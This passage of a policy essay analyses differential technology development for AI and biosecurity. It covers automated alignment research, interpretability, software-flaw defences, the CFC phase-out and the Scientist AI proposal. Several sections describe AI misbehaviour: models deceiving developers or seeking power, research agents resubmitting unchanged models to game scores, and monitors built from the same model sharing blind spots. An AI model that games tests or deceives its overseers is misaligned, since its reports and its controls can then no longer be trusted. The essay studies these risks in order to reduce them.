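They do not always need a single forecast, though. In the earlier example of quantum-safe encryption, an organisation whose messages must stay secret for S years has to switch within T − S years if a quantum computer will arrive in T years. If S is 10 and experts think 10, 15 and 30 are all plausible values of T, the deadline is today, in five years or in twenty. An organisation that switches now protects its new messages in all three cases, without having to decide which expert is right. If the computer takes 30 years, the organisation's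 only loss is that it paid for the change earlier than necessary.

Other choices are harder. Suppose a workshop produces four plausible futures, each with the same potential harm, and a funder can afford one of two defences:

- A specialised defence prevents 90 per cent of the harm in one of the futures and none in the others.
- A general defence prevents 40 per cent of the harm in all four.

The specialised defence prevents 0.9p of the expected harm, where p is the probability of the future it suits, and the general defence prevents 0.4. The specialised defence is therefore better if p is more than 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44 per cent. The workshop cannot settle whether p is that high by showing that all four futures are plausible. Guston suggests that plausibility may complement probability or even be an alternative to it, and it does help people decide which futures to discuss. But this funder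 must either estimate p or use a rule that doesn't require it, such as choosing the defence with the better worst case, which would be the general one.

This objection applies most strongly to decisions to delay a technology. A transmissible vaccine might stop an animal disease from reaching people, but someone might also use the same techniques to spread a pathogen. Discussing both futures would show people what they disagree about, but not whether to delay the vaccine. To decide that, they would have to give one future more weight than the other.

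In practice the two approaches are closer than this dispute suggests. Urueña found that most of the exercises he studied concentrated on the possible impacts of a technology, especially harmful ones. A funder using the principle to look for harms and reduce them would be doing much the same thing. Urueña considers the exercises' focus too narrow, partly because organisers often don't examine who gets to decide whether an impact is positive or negative.

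### Does public involvement give critics a veto?

People who want faster innovation are likely to make the opposite complaint, that responsible innovation gives too much power to critics. Technology Liberation Front's *Are Permissionless Innovation and Responsible Innovation Compatible* (2017) compares it with two opposing approaches: permissionless innovation, which leaves people free to try new technologies unless somebody makes a strong case for stopping them, and the precautionary principle, which roughly holds that uncertainty about serious harm is itself a reason to hold back. The essay describes responsible innovation as an effort to build certain values and design choices into products before their release. If that is a condition of release, whoever judges whether a product meets it can keep the product off the market.

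Such a veto could do harm because critics may also use it against protective technologies. In the earlier example, a weapon carried a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, and a defence that arrived after ten years kept the total risk just under 10 per cent. If objections delayed the defence by another five years, the risk would rise to 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14 per cent. Anyone who insists on consultation should consider this added risk, which is easy to overlook because the people consulted may never see it.

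Guston's account partly defends the tradition. He places anticipatory governance between "doing" and "banning", and lists many measures in that range, including licences, liability rules, standards, testing and codes of conduct. Participants in a public discussion can influence any of these without being able to stop the technology. But the consultation may be for show if participants have no power over the result, and giving them a great deal of power starts to resemble a veto. A funder can reduce this difficulty by saying in advance which decisions are open and who will make them.

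Sandberg thinks differential technology development preserves the freedom to innovate, which he considers very important in an open society. He is mainly interested in accelerating protective technologies, which a funder can do without forbidding anything. He also expects the principle to win political support more easily than a ban would. Even so, he says it will fail where people see the choice as zero-sum, as when money for a safer field comes out of a rival field's budget.

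Under Sandbrink's rule for biosecurity, nobody should develop the ability to create pandemics until people can robustly contain them. This delay is a conditional veto, which may well be justified when the harm could be that large. But someone must decide when the condition has been met, and a determined critic could keep asking for better containment.

### From "principle" to "consideration"

Sandbrink and colleagues changed their own description of the idea between 2022 and 2024. The abstracts differ as follows:

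| | 2022 preprint | December 2023 revision | 2024 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Differential technology development, a "responsible innovation principle" | Differential technology development, an "innovation governance consideration" | Risk-sensitive innovation |
| What it involves | It "calls for" using risk-reducing interactions by affecting relative timing | "Considering opportunities" to affect relative timing | Using interactions between technologies to reduce specific risks |
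| Risk-increasing technologies | Delay | Delay or halt | Delay or halt |
| Relation to responsible innovation | Past efforts mostly shaped individual technologies | "Not a substitute" for broader governance, but "one lens" | No mention |
| Use late in a harmful technology's spread | May still help | No mention | No mention |
| Risks from synthetic biology and AI | "Potential catastrophic risks" | "Potential risks" | "Risks" |

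The abstracts contain no reasons for these changes, but the changes matter to anyone who wants to apply the idea because the versions have different requirements.

A principle that calls for action gives a funder a reason to favour the safer order, and the funder would need to justify ignoring it. A consideration is easier to satisfy, because the funder could look at the opportunities to change the timing, decide that none was worthwhile, and still meet the 2023 wording. That flexibility may be an improvement where the harms are hard to foresee. Fisher and colleagues mention work by Holbrook and Briggle, who argue for a limited role for principles in science policy so that governments can act in time. But a consideration also gives less protection against a funder who would rather not act.

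Adding "halt" stretches the principle, which is about the order in which technologies arrive, because a halted technology may never arrive. Halting fits better if it means a long delay, as it would have to for a basic capability if the completion conjecture were true. A halt also denies people the technology's benefits for as long as it lasts, which makes it more important who takes part in the decision.

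In the 2024 abstract, Sandbrink and colleagues no longer say that responsible innovation has concentrated on individual technologies or that their approach cannot replace broader governance. These omissions do not mean that they had abandoned the field, and their language did not become steadily more cautious. In 2023 they wrote that their approach "may be particularly promising" for risks from synthetic biology and AI, whereas in 2024 they proposed that it "can also address" them.

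The 2023 wording is probably the most useful of the three for a public funder, because it allows for a further stage of deliberation after the technologies are compared. A funder working from the 2024 abstract alone would have to add that stage.

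## Which AI technologies count as safety or defensive technologies?

A funder who applies the principle to AI first has to specify which risk to reduce. Two come up most often. One is misalignment, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them. The other is misuse, where the system works as intended but people use it to attack computer networks or help build a biological weapon. A technology that greatly reduces one of these risks may do almost nothing about the other.

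### Sorting the candidates

For misalignment, the AI system causes the risk, and anyone it can affect bears that risk. Training that changes the system's behavior is a safety technology because it modifies the technology that causes the risk. For misuse, the cause is an AI system that helps an attacker. Training that system to refuse harmful requests is also a safety technology. Repairing the software that the attacker hopes to break into is defensive because it leaves the attacker's AI unchanged.

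| Candidate | Named risk | Effect on the AI system | Class | Possible new risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Misalignment | Modifies it | Safety | Companies deploy the system sooner |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Misuse | Modifies it | Safety | The system refuses harmless requests too |
| Interpretability | Misalignment | Modifies it only if developers act on what they find | Safety, if they do | Developers become overconfident |
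| AI tool that finds and repairs software flaws | Cyber misuse | Leaves the attacker's AI unchanged | Defensive | Attackers use the same tool |
| Vaccine against a whole class of viruses | Biological misuse | Leaves the attacker's AI unchanged | Defensive | The research also informs attackers |

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar distinction for misalignment. Its model-level measures, such as better oversight and robust training, are meant to produce an aligned system, while its system-level measures, such as monitoring and access control, are meant to limit the harm if the system is misaligned anyway. The model-level measures are clearly safety technologies. The system-level ones raise the seat belt problem again, since monitoring that a company builds into its product is arguably part of the product.

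An AI tool that finds software flaws is hard to classify because attackers could use it too. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that advanced AI is generally neither offensive nor defensive in itself. The same pattern-recognition methods can detect an intrusion or help to design one. It therefore makes more sense to classify applications than models. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* makes a compatible distinction between shaping the underlying AI technology and speeding up particular uses of it that improve safety.

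### Alignment training and an automated attempt at it

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to shape its behaviour. Alignment training is the part of this further training meant to make the model behave as they intend. They might show it examples of good answers, or pairs of answers with the better one marked. Sandberg considers this a very clear case for differential technology development, because he thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before a method of making it safe.

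People do most of this research by proposing a method, testing it and checking that it has not broken anything else. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an attempt to have AI agents do these steps. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, where Kirchner works. They worked on small, openly available models and tried to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

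Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, chose a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the target model for about half an hour on one processor. It could not copy answers from a stronger model. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public tests. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

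(trained score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect, closed 75 per cent of the gap (0.45 ÷ 0.6). The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the tests. Closing 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third gives an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not score well while neglecting one test. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

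Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The top-scoring method for each failure also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than the original models in nearly all comparisons on Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial situations over several exchanges. When agents trained against a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

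Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while six human proposals averaged 20 per cent. This contrast is a little misleading because the best human proposal was much better than the average one, and Anthropic puts the best automated method only 20 per cent ahead of it. The humans also had one attempt each, without seeing results, whereas the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so benefits from luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the comparison as direct. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human, so the experiment is better evidence that automated search is cheap than that it has surpassed good researchers.

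A further experiment came closer to real use. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap with some 2,400 examples, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. That is impressive for so little time and data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri score that was used to measure the result, whereas Petri had been an independent check in the main experiments. The Sonnet-trained version and the released one might therefore differ by more than seven points on failures that Petri does not cover.

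*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some failures to resist disguised requests. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents outperformed humans at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker one to supervise it. Most of this research comes from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, so replication elsewhere would be valuable.

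#### What the agents cannot measure

Chen and colleagues first posted their study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized", which is fairer because the agents need a test to improve against, and there is no test for a failure nobody has noticed. They also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

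The UK's AI Security Institute is more worried about research that has no clear test of success. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) write that researchers cannot safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal. People often judge this poorly, and AI agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that humans overlook. Bowkis and colleagues think this could lead a company to believe that a misaligned system is safe, even if no agent intended to mislead anyone.

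They also worry that some evidence is less independent than it looks. Suppose five tests each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a misaligned system. The chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000 (0.2⁵) if they fail independently, but 1 in 5 if they share one blind spot. Agents built from the same model are likely to share blind spots. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the monitor that looked for cheating. The monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged model in hope of a luckier score, but it is hard to know what it missed.

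#### Which research speeds up more?

Speeding up alignment research changes the order in which technologies arrive only if research that makes AI more capable speeds up less. Suppose that, at today's pace, a dangerous system is six years away and the method needed to align it is nine years away. If automation doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the system arrives in three years and the method in four and a half. This halves the time the system exists without the method, which helps, but the system still arrives first. The method arrives first only if automation speeds up alignment research more than one and a half times as much as capability research.

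There are reasons to expect AI to help capability research more than alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues note that capability researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, so they learn quickly from each attempt. Chen and colleagues share this concern, noting that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but that some serious failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI can help alignment research as much as it already helps companies build its successors.

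### Interpretability

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model. A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers, and researchers try to work out what these represent. They might compare the numbers when a model flatters a user with the numbers when it answers honestly. A consistent difference gives a direction associated with flattery. Subtracting some multiple of this direction from the numbers while the model is writing should make it flatter people less. This technique is called activation steering.

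Steering fits the definition of a safety technology because it modifies the model, which reading the model's internal numbers alone does not do. Accordingly, Google DeepMind's plan lists interpretability among the techniques that can make its other measures more effective, rather than as a separate line of defence.

In the August study, for example, 98 per cent of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Anthropic explains that the agents used activation steering to produce cleaner examples than they could get by prompting, then trained the model on those examples so that it didn't need steering afterwards. In one comparison, agents with all their usual resources closed about 23 per cent of the sycophancy gap, while agents without access to one another's results closed 17 per cent. In a second comparison, agents with all their usual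 resources closed about 29 per cent, while those without the initial literature review closed 21 per cent.

These figures show modest success for the whole procedure, but not how much steering contributed, because neither comparison removed steering and each condition was run only once. Steering also changes only behaviours that researchers have already identified. The greater hope is that interpretability will expose problems that behavioural tests miss, but Bowkis and colleagues class internal measurements as indirect evidence of alignment that someone still has to interpret.

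### Does safety research also speed up AI?

A model that does what its developers want is safer, and it is also a better product. This makes alignment different from carbon capture, which does not help a power station generate electricity. If alignment research speeds up the development of the systems it is supposed to make safe, funding it may bring forward the risks as well as the means of reducing them.

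Sandberg's own argument for alignment suggests that the effect could be large. Keeping a system away from people, as factories do with industrial robots, rules out many of the most valuable uses of AI, such as autonomous vehicles and answering open-ended questions. He thinks shaping a system's motivations is more feasible than confining it. But if good motivations make those uses possible, companies will want alignment research for commercial reasons too.

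Several of the failures in the August study are commercial problems, because businesses don't want an assistant that invents facts, hides its uncertainty or obeys instructions planted in somebody else's document. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as spreading slowly in safety-critical areas. If unreliability is one reason for this, fixing it will speed up adoption. The automated system that Chen and colleagues released is also a general tool for improving test scores. Somebody could presumably replace the safety tests with programming tests and use the system to make models more capable.

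Safety assessments can have the same effect. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues outline, a company deploys its next agent once the evidence of safety is good enough, then uses that agent for further research. Each convincing assessment therefore lets the company move on to a more capable system, even if the assessment is wrong.

Safety training can also make a model less useful by causing it to refuse more requests, as Anthropic notes. Chen and colleagues had to discard some of the agents' methods because they damaged the models' general abilities, and several human proposals failed for the same reason. These failures suggest that making a model safer does not reliably make it more capable. But Chen and colleagues checked only for losses in ability, not for gains such as better mathematics, so their study does not show how often alignment training makes models more capable.

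A safety method's effect on when a system is deployed may matter more than its ability to reduce risk. In a hypothetical example, a system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if a company deploys it today. The company plans to wait four years, when other research will have reduced the chance to 6 per cent. A new alignment method then cuts the risk by three-tenths, whatever the deployment date. If the company keeps to its plan, the risk falls to 4.2 per cent. If the method encourages the company to deploy immediately, the risk is 7 per cent, higher than the 6 per cent expected without the method.

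Whether companies or governments would wait depends partly on their rivals. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled states deciding whether to deploy a technology before learning how to make it less dangerous. When the rivalry was moderately hostile, a state that had fallen behind did not use the risky technology unless it caught up with the leader. Highly hostile rivals could behave differently. Dafoe is also one of the five people who restated the principle, so they would have known about this difficulty.

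Alignment research is still worth funding, since a world with capable AI and no alignment research would be worse than either outcome in the example. But this argument affects which projects a public funder should choose. Companies already have good reason to stop their products from inventing facts, but less reason to study power seeking that rarely appears in ordinary use or to look for failures that would delay a release. Public money for these two kinds of research is less likely to fund work a company would have done anyway or to hasten deployment. Nielsen makes the point more generally, recasting the alignment problem as one of aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, including its markets, with differential technology development.

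An alignment method protects people only from systems whose developers use it. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, quotes a warning that making a technology safer may be difficult unless one developer, or a few that coordinate, lead the field. When no such leader or group exists, defensive technologies are more attractive because other people can build them without the developers' help.

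### Finding and repairing software flaws

A software flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider do something the program's makers did not intend, such as read other people's files. To remove one, somebody has to find it, confirm that it is dangerous, write a fix (called a patch), test that the patch breaks nothing else, and get it installed on every affected computer. AI can help with most of these steps, but installation often depends on the computers' owners.

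Attackers can use AI to find the same flaws. Corsi and colleagues think attackers often have the easier task, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything. Defenders have to integrate their measures across many systems and keep adapting them. But Corsi and colleagues also called the overall balance unclear and contentious. They wrote in December 2024, before the Claude models in the August study existed, and they gave reasons for an imbalance but did not measure it.

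A simple model shows why equal access to AI need not favour attackers. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The defender searches first and repairs everything it finds, and then an attacker searches for what is left. If each has an independent probability p of finding any particular flaw, the attacker ends up with 100 × (1 − p) × p flaws on average:

| Probability of finding each flaw | Flaws left after repair | Flaws the attacker finds |
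|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 99% | 1 | about 1 |

Better tools for finding software flaws help attackers at first, because defenders still miss many flaws. Once the tools find more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps defenders, because fewer flaws are left for attackers to find. If both sides use the same AI model, they will also tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever searches first. Software companies can usually search first by checking a program before they release it. AI developers can help by restricting the release of their strongest cyber capabilities while defenders use them.

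A single remaining flaw may still be enough for an attacker. The model also assumes that repairs are instant, but a flaw stays open until someone writes a patch and owners install it. If this takes d days and an attacker has a chance q of discovering the flaw on any given day, the chance of discovery before the repair is complete is 1 − (1 − q)ᵈ.

Suppose that writing a patch takes 20 days, installing it everywhere takes another 40, and an attacker has a 0.5 per cent chance each day of discovering the flaw. The chance of discovery over those 60 days is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or about 26 per cent. If AI cuts the time to write the patch to two days but doubles the attacker's daily chance to 1 per cent, the chance of discovery rises to 1 − 0.99⁴², or about 34 per cent. The defender is worse off despite writing the patch ten times faster, because installation still takes 40 days. If installation time also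 fell to 10 days, the chance would drop to about 11 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but the lesson for funders is fairly robust. Funding tools that find flaws can waste money, or even do harm, if nobody can install the patches quickly. A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was. Automatic updates and money to replace old equipment may reduce the risk more than an AI that finds flaws, especially in power grids and factories that use the same machines for decades.

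### Biological defences in a world with AI

AI could make biological attacks easier. Sandberg expects AI-supported genomics and automated laboratories to make dangerous work possible for far more people. Corsi and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The same knowledge that helps researchers discover treatments could help someone design a harmful agent.

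Biosecurity researchers already wanted most of the useful defences, such as masks and cleaner air. AI changes how soon people may need them and how much they can rely on recognising a known threat. Sandberg therefore wants DNA order screening to do more than compare orders with lists of known pathogens. He also thinks better detection and faster vaccine development, which are valuable in any case, become more urgent if biotechnology accelerates.

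AI may also help vaccine developers, but it will shorten some stages more than others. Even if designing a vaccine took an afternoon, someone would still have to test it on people, manufacture it and deliver it. As with software patches, the slowest stage limits how fast the whole process can go.

Some of Sandberg's other biological proposals are safety technologies. Researchers who modify a pathogen could build in a weak point. Engineers could also give a modified organism a different genetic code, so that it cannot exchange genes with natural ones. These precautions could prevent an accident from spreading, but they would not prevent misuse, because a terrorist would leave them out. By contrast, Safe Genes, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, has studied ways to inhibit gene editing and to clean up after modified organisms escape. Such a method could also be a defensive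 technology against deliberate releases if it worked on organisms whose makers did not cooperate.

### Can defences suffice in every domain?

Some people hope that defensive technology can make advanced AI safe enough without heavy regulation. The best-known version of this idea is defensive acceleration, which Vitalik Buterin proposed in 2023. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher doubt that it would work. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours building the capacity to halt advanced AI development worldwide.

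Barnett and Scher begin by assuming that, under light regulation, powerful AI eventually reaches many people, including terrorists. The threat of retaliation can deter another government but not someone who is willing to die, so a government has to be able to block each kind of attack. Barnett and Scher think that some weapons, particularly biological ones, will be much easier to build than to defend against. A strategy based on defence alone would have to succeed in every domain where an attack could be catastrophic, which they call "a very strong requirement".

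If there were ten domains of dangerous technology and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of an adequate defence, the chance that all ten would have one would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Six thoughts on AI safety* makes a similar argument. Anyone who claims that defences are enough has to show that a defence against every dangerous technology is possible and that defenders will have time to build it.

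*Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, a blog post, is more optimistic. It argues that technology should be the first line of defence because it leaves people more choice, and that policy should be reserved for serious problems that technology cannot solve. It also argues that there is good reason to think defences can lower the risks enough to make AI worth pursuing. The slow spread of new technologies may not give defenders time to prepare, because the slowness that *AI as Normal Technology* describes is in safety-critical areas, which include many of the places that most need defending. Criminals can adopt new AI tools without the caution that a hospital needs.

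The strongest reply is that a defence can be worth having without being sufficient, and the restated principle does not require sufficiency. A funder can combine vaccines with restrictions on dangerous materials, safer AI models and some delay, and each reduces the burden on the others. If restrictions stop nine attempts in ten, a vaccine programme has to deal with only the remaining one. Sandberg compares the approach to teaching cities to withstand a siege, which was unlikely to end war, and thinks it looks feasible in some domains but by no means all.

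Barnett and Scher accept much of this. They say that defensive acceleration may avoid some risks in practice, and that controlling the supply of dangerous materials could make it more viable, although such controls would probably require much more government involvement. They suggest that monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some biological risks at small cost, and their research agenda includes finding and building the most important defences. They argue persuasively that governments should not rely on defence alone, but this is a reason to fund other measures as well, without cutting funding for defences.

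### When the attacker is the AI system

Defences against misuse generally target people who need an AI system's help to cause harm. Refusal training, for example, can stop a model from answering a terrorist's request, but a misaligned system may cause harm even when nobody makes a harmful request. Checking customers' identities has the same limitation, because such a system could cause harm even if every customer were honest.

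Other defences help against both risks. A patched computer is harder for either a person or an AI to break into, and a mask filters a virus whatever its origin. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that defences could reduce the danger from misaligned systems by limiting how much harm anyone could do, if they worked in all the relevant domains. That condition is harder to meet against a misaligned system. If the system is more capable than the people who built the defences, it may think of something they did not prepare for. It also may not need to attack from outside, because its owners could already have given it authority over money, equipment or research.

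Defences that rely on AI also depend on that AI being aligned. Suppose a company uses an AI model to find flaws in its software, write the patches and check them. This may be an excellent defence against a human criminal, but if the model is misaligned, the company has given the attacker control of its defence. A second copy of the same model is a poor safeguard, because both are likely to share the same fault. Barnett and Scher conclude that a strategy of light regulation and strong defences still depends on alignment being a relatively easy problem.

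A funder mainly worried about terrorists can therefore put most of its money into patches, vaccines and protective equipment, and may never need to understand how an AI model works. A funder mainly worried about misalignment also has to fund alignment research, and should prefer defences that people can test without trusting the AI system they are meant to guard against.

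## Could a safer kind of AI substitute for a riskier one?

A funder worried about misaligned AI could also look for a different kind of AI that gives people much of what they want with less danger. People have made a similar substitution worldwide at least once, when they replaced ozone-depleting substances. Sandberg counts the replacements among his examples of substitute technologies, and their history is a useful guide to what a substitute for risky AI would need.

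### How the world replaced CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were themselves a substitute. Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which could poison people when they leaked. Around 1930, chemists working for General Motors introduced CFCs, which do not burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers later put them in air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids for electronics.

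In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine, and one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

A replacement refrigerant had to boil at about the right temperature and be safe to keep in a kitchen. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, boils at about −30°C. Its main successor, HFC-134a, boils at about −26°C and contains no chlorine. It mixes poorly with the mineral oil in older compressors, so engineers had to change the lubricant and some of the parts. Other uses of CFCs needed other replacements. Makers of spray cans switched to pumps or to hydrocarbons, which are flammable, and some electronics companies found ways to avoid cleaning their circuit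 boards.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, looked for alternatives in the 1970s but scaled back the search around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. HFC-134a cost several times as much as CFC-12, so few customers would have chosen it on their own. In 1986 the company said it could have substitutes ready in about five years, but neither the market nor regulation had given it enough reason to invest.

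In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments gave companies a reason to replace CFCs. The protocol first required countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later revisions required rich countries to stop by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch. Because the limits were coming, companies invested in developing substitute chemicals and redesigning the machines that used CFCs. As substitutes appeared, governments could agree to stricter limits.

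The new chemicals, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not damage the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the planet about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The figure for CFC-12 is about 10,900, so the replacement was also nearly eight times better for the climate. But demand for cooling was growing fast, and an eightfold increase in use would have cancelled that gain. In 2016 governments agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80 per cent over about three decades. One successor for car air conditioners hardly warms the climate, but it is slightly flammable and breaks down into a long-lasting pollutant.

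This was still a great success. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. Waiting for a perfect refrigerant would have been far worse than fixing the HFC problem later.

### Four tests for a substitute

The first two tests below come from the definition of a substitute technology, and the CFC case adds the other two:

1. **Similar benefit.** It does the job that people wanted the original for, although different jobs may need different substitutes.
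2. **Less risk.** Total harm falls, after counting new harms and any increase in use.
3. **Tolerable cost.** Users can afford the switch, including any redesign. HFC-134a was expensive by the kilogram, but the refrigerant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator.
4. **Something that moves users across.** Solar panels eventually attracted buyers by becoming cheap, whereas CFC users needed a legal deadline.

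People worry most about AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by planning and acting with little supervision. Sandberg warns that differential technology development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict and often mix good with bad. The first test is also hard to apply to a substitute for agents. CFCs had a handful of main uses, but people want agents for almost any work that can be done on a computer, so a substitute may pass the test for some jobs and fail it for others.

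### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a substitute they call Scientist AI. They think an agent needs intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals to be dangerous. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, limit its actions to giving probabilities as answers, and have no goals.

It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. Theories get more weight the better they predict the data and the simpler they are. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial weight.

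Suppose two theories fit the data equally well. The simpler one predicts that a proposed action is harmless. The other takes two more bits to describe and gives the action a 90 per cent chance of causing harm. Because of those two bits, the simpler theory gets four times the weight, so the system estimates the chance of harm at 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. A system that relied only on the best theory would estimate it at zero. This caution is one of the design's main attractions.

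Bengio and colleagues also want to change what the system learns from text. An ordinary language model first learns to predict which words people will write next, so it may learn to imitate their goals, including the wish to survive. Scientist AI would record that somebody wrote a statement, and treat the statement's truth as only one possible reason they wrote it. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, explains in *The Case for Scientist AI* that the system would then learn to estimate whether statements are true.

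The developers would never reward the system for what happens after it answers, because a predictor rewarded for long-run accuracy might learn to make the world more predictable. An election forecast can also change the votes it is meant to predict. To avoid such effects, users could ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. The system would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder for the system to pursue a plan across many answers.

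#### The formal safety argument

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They concentrate on harms that would require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly underestimating the danger of each step in a plan. Their main result has the form:

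probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

These numbers are invented, and the paper argues that R and C are small but doesn't measure them. The claim that C is small seems more doubtful. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, but training finds them because it rewards accuracy. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training would never reward danger, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence. That is plausible, but it needs to be tested on real networks.

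The result also compares the predictor with an ideal reasoner given the same data. If the data contain no hint of some hazard, the ideal reasoner would miss it too. The argument doesn't cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

#### What exists by late 2026

LawZero started with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers but no released model. One paper reports an experiment on whether existing language models detect when researchers disturb their internal activity. The experiment is relevant to safety but does not test Scientist AI.

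The 2026 safety paper specifies what the step separating claims from facts must achieve, but does not include a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to check them. LawZero (2026) then announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale.

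Bengio has since become more worried that time is short. He told CBS News that LawZero had moved to shorter-term goals (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). It now wants to show that developers can train AI without almost systematically teaching it to cheat on tasks and hide the cheating.

No finished Scientist AI exists to compare with an agent, and the short-term version of the plan is not really a substitute for an agent. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose adapting an existing language model into a guardrail in the short term and training a full Scientist AI from scratch in the longer term. The guardrail would estimate the chance that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if the chance is too high. An agent with a guardrail is still an agent, so this use makes Scientist AI a safety technology if the guardrail counts as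 part of the agent, and a defensive technology otherwise.

Cost is a problem for both uses. According to TRT World, Bengio told The Guardian that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Running a second model of similar size to check the first could considerably increase a company's computing bill. LawZero hopes to demonstrate the method on a small scale and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

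### AI services and narrow scientific models

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed another alternative, which he called comprehensive AI services. He argued that highly advanced AI could take the form of many services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. Together, these services could do almost anything people asked, including developing new services.

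For example, one service might propose designs for a bridge, another might estimate their strength and a third might look for faults. People would choose the final design. None of the services would need a lasting goal of its own. Services could still speed up AI research by automating many separate parts of the work, without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler accepted that some services might act as agents, but for bounded tasks.

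A set of separate AI services can do more jobs than Scientist AI, which only answers questions, but its safety depends on the boundaries between services. If a company adds a program that chooses which services to call and keeps going until it reaches a goal, the combination may behave much like the agent it was meant to replace. Development since 2019 has also partly moved away from separate services. Companies have trained general models that can translate, write code and check designs, then given those models tools for taking actions. Customers may find one such system more convenient than many separate services.

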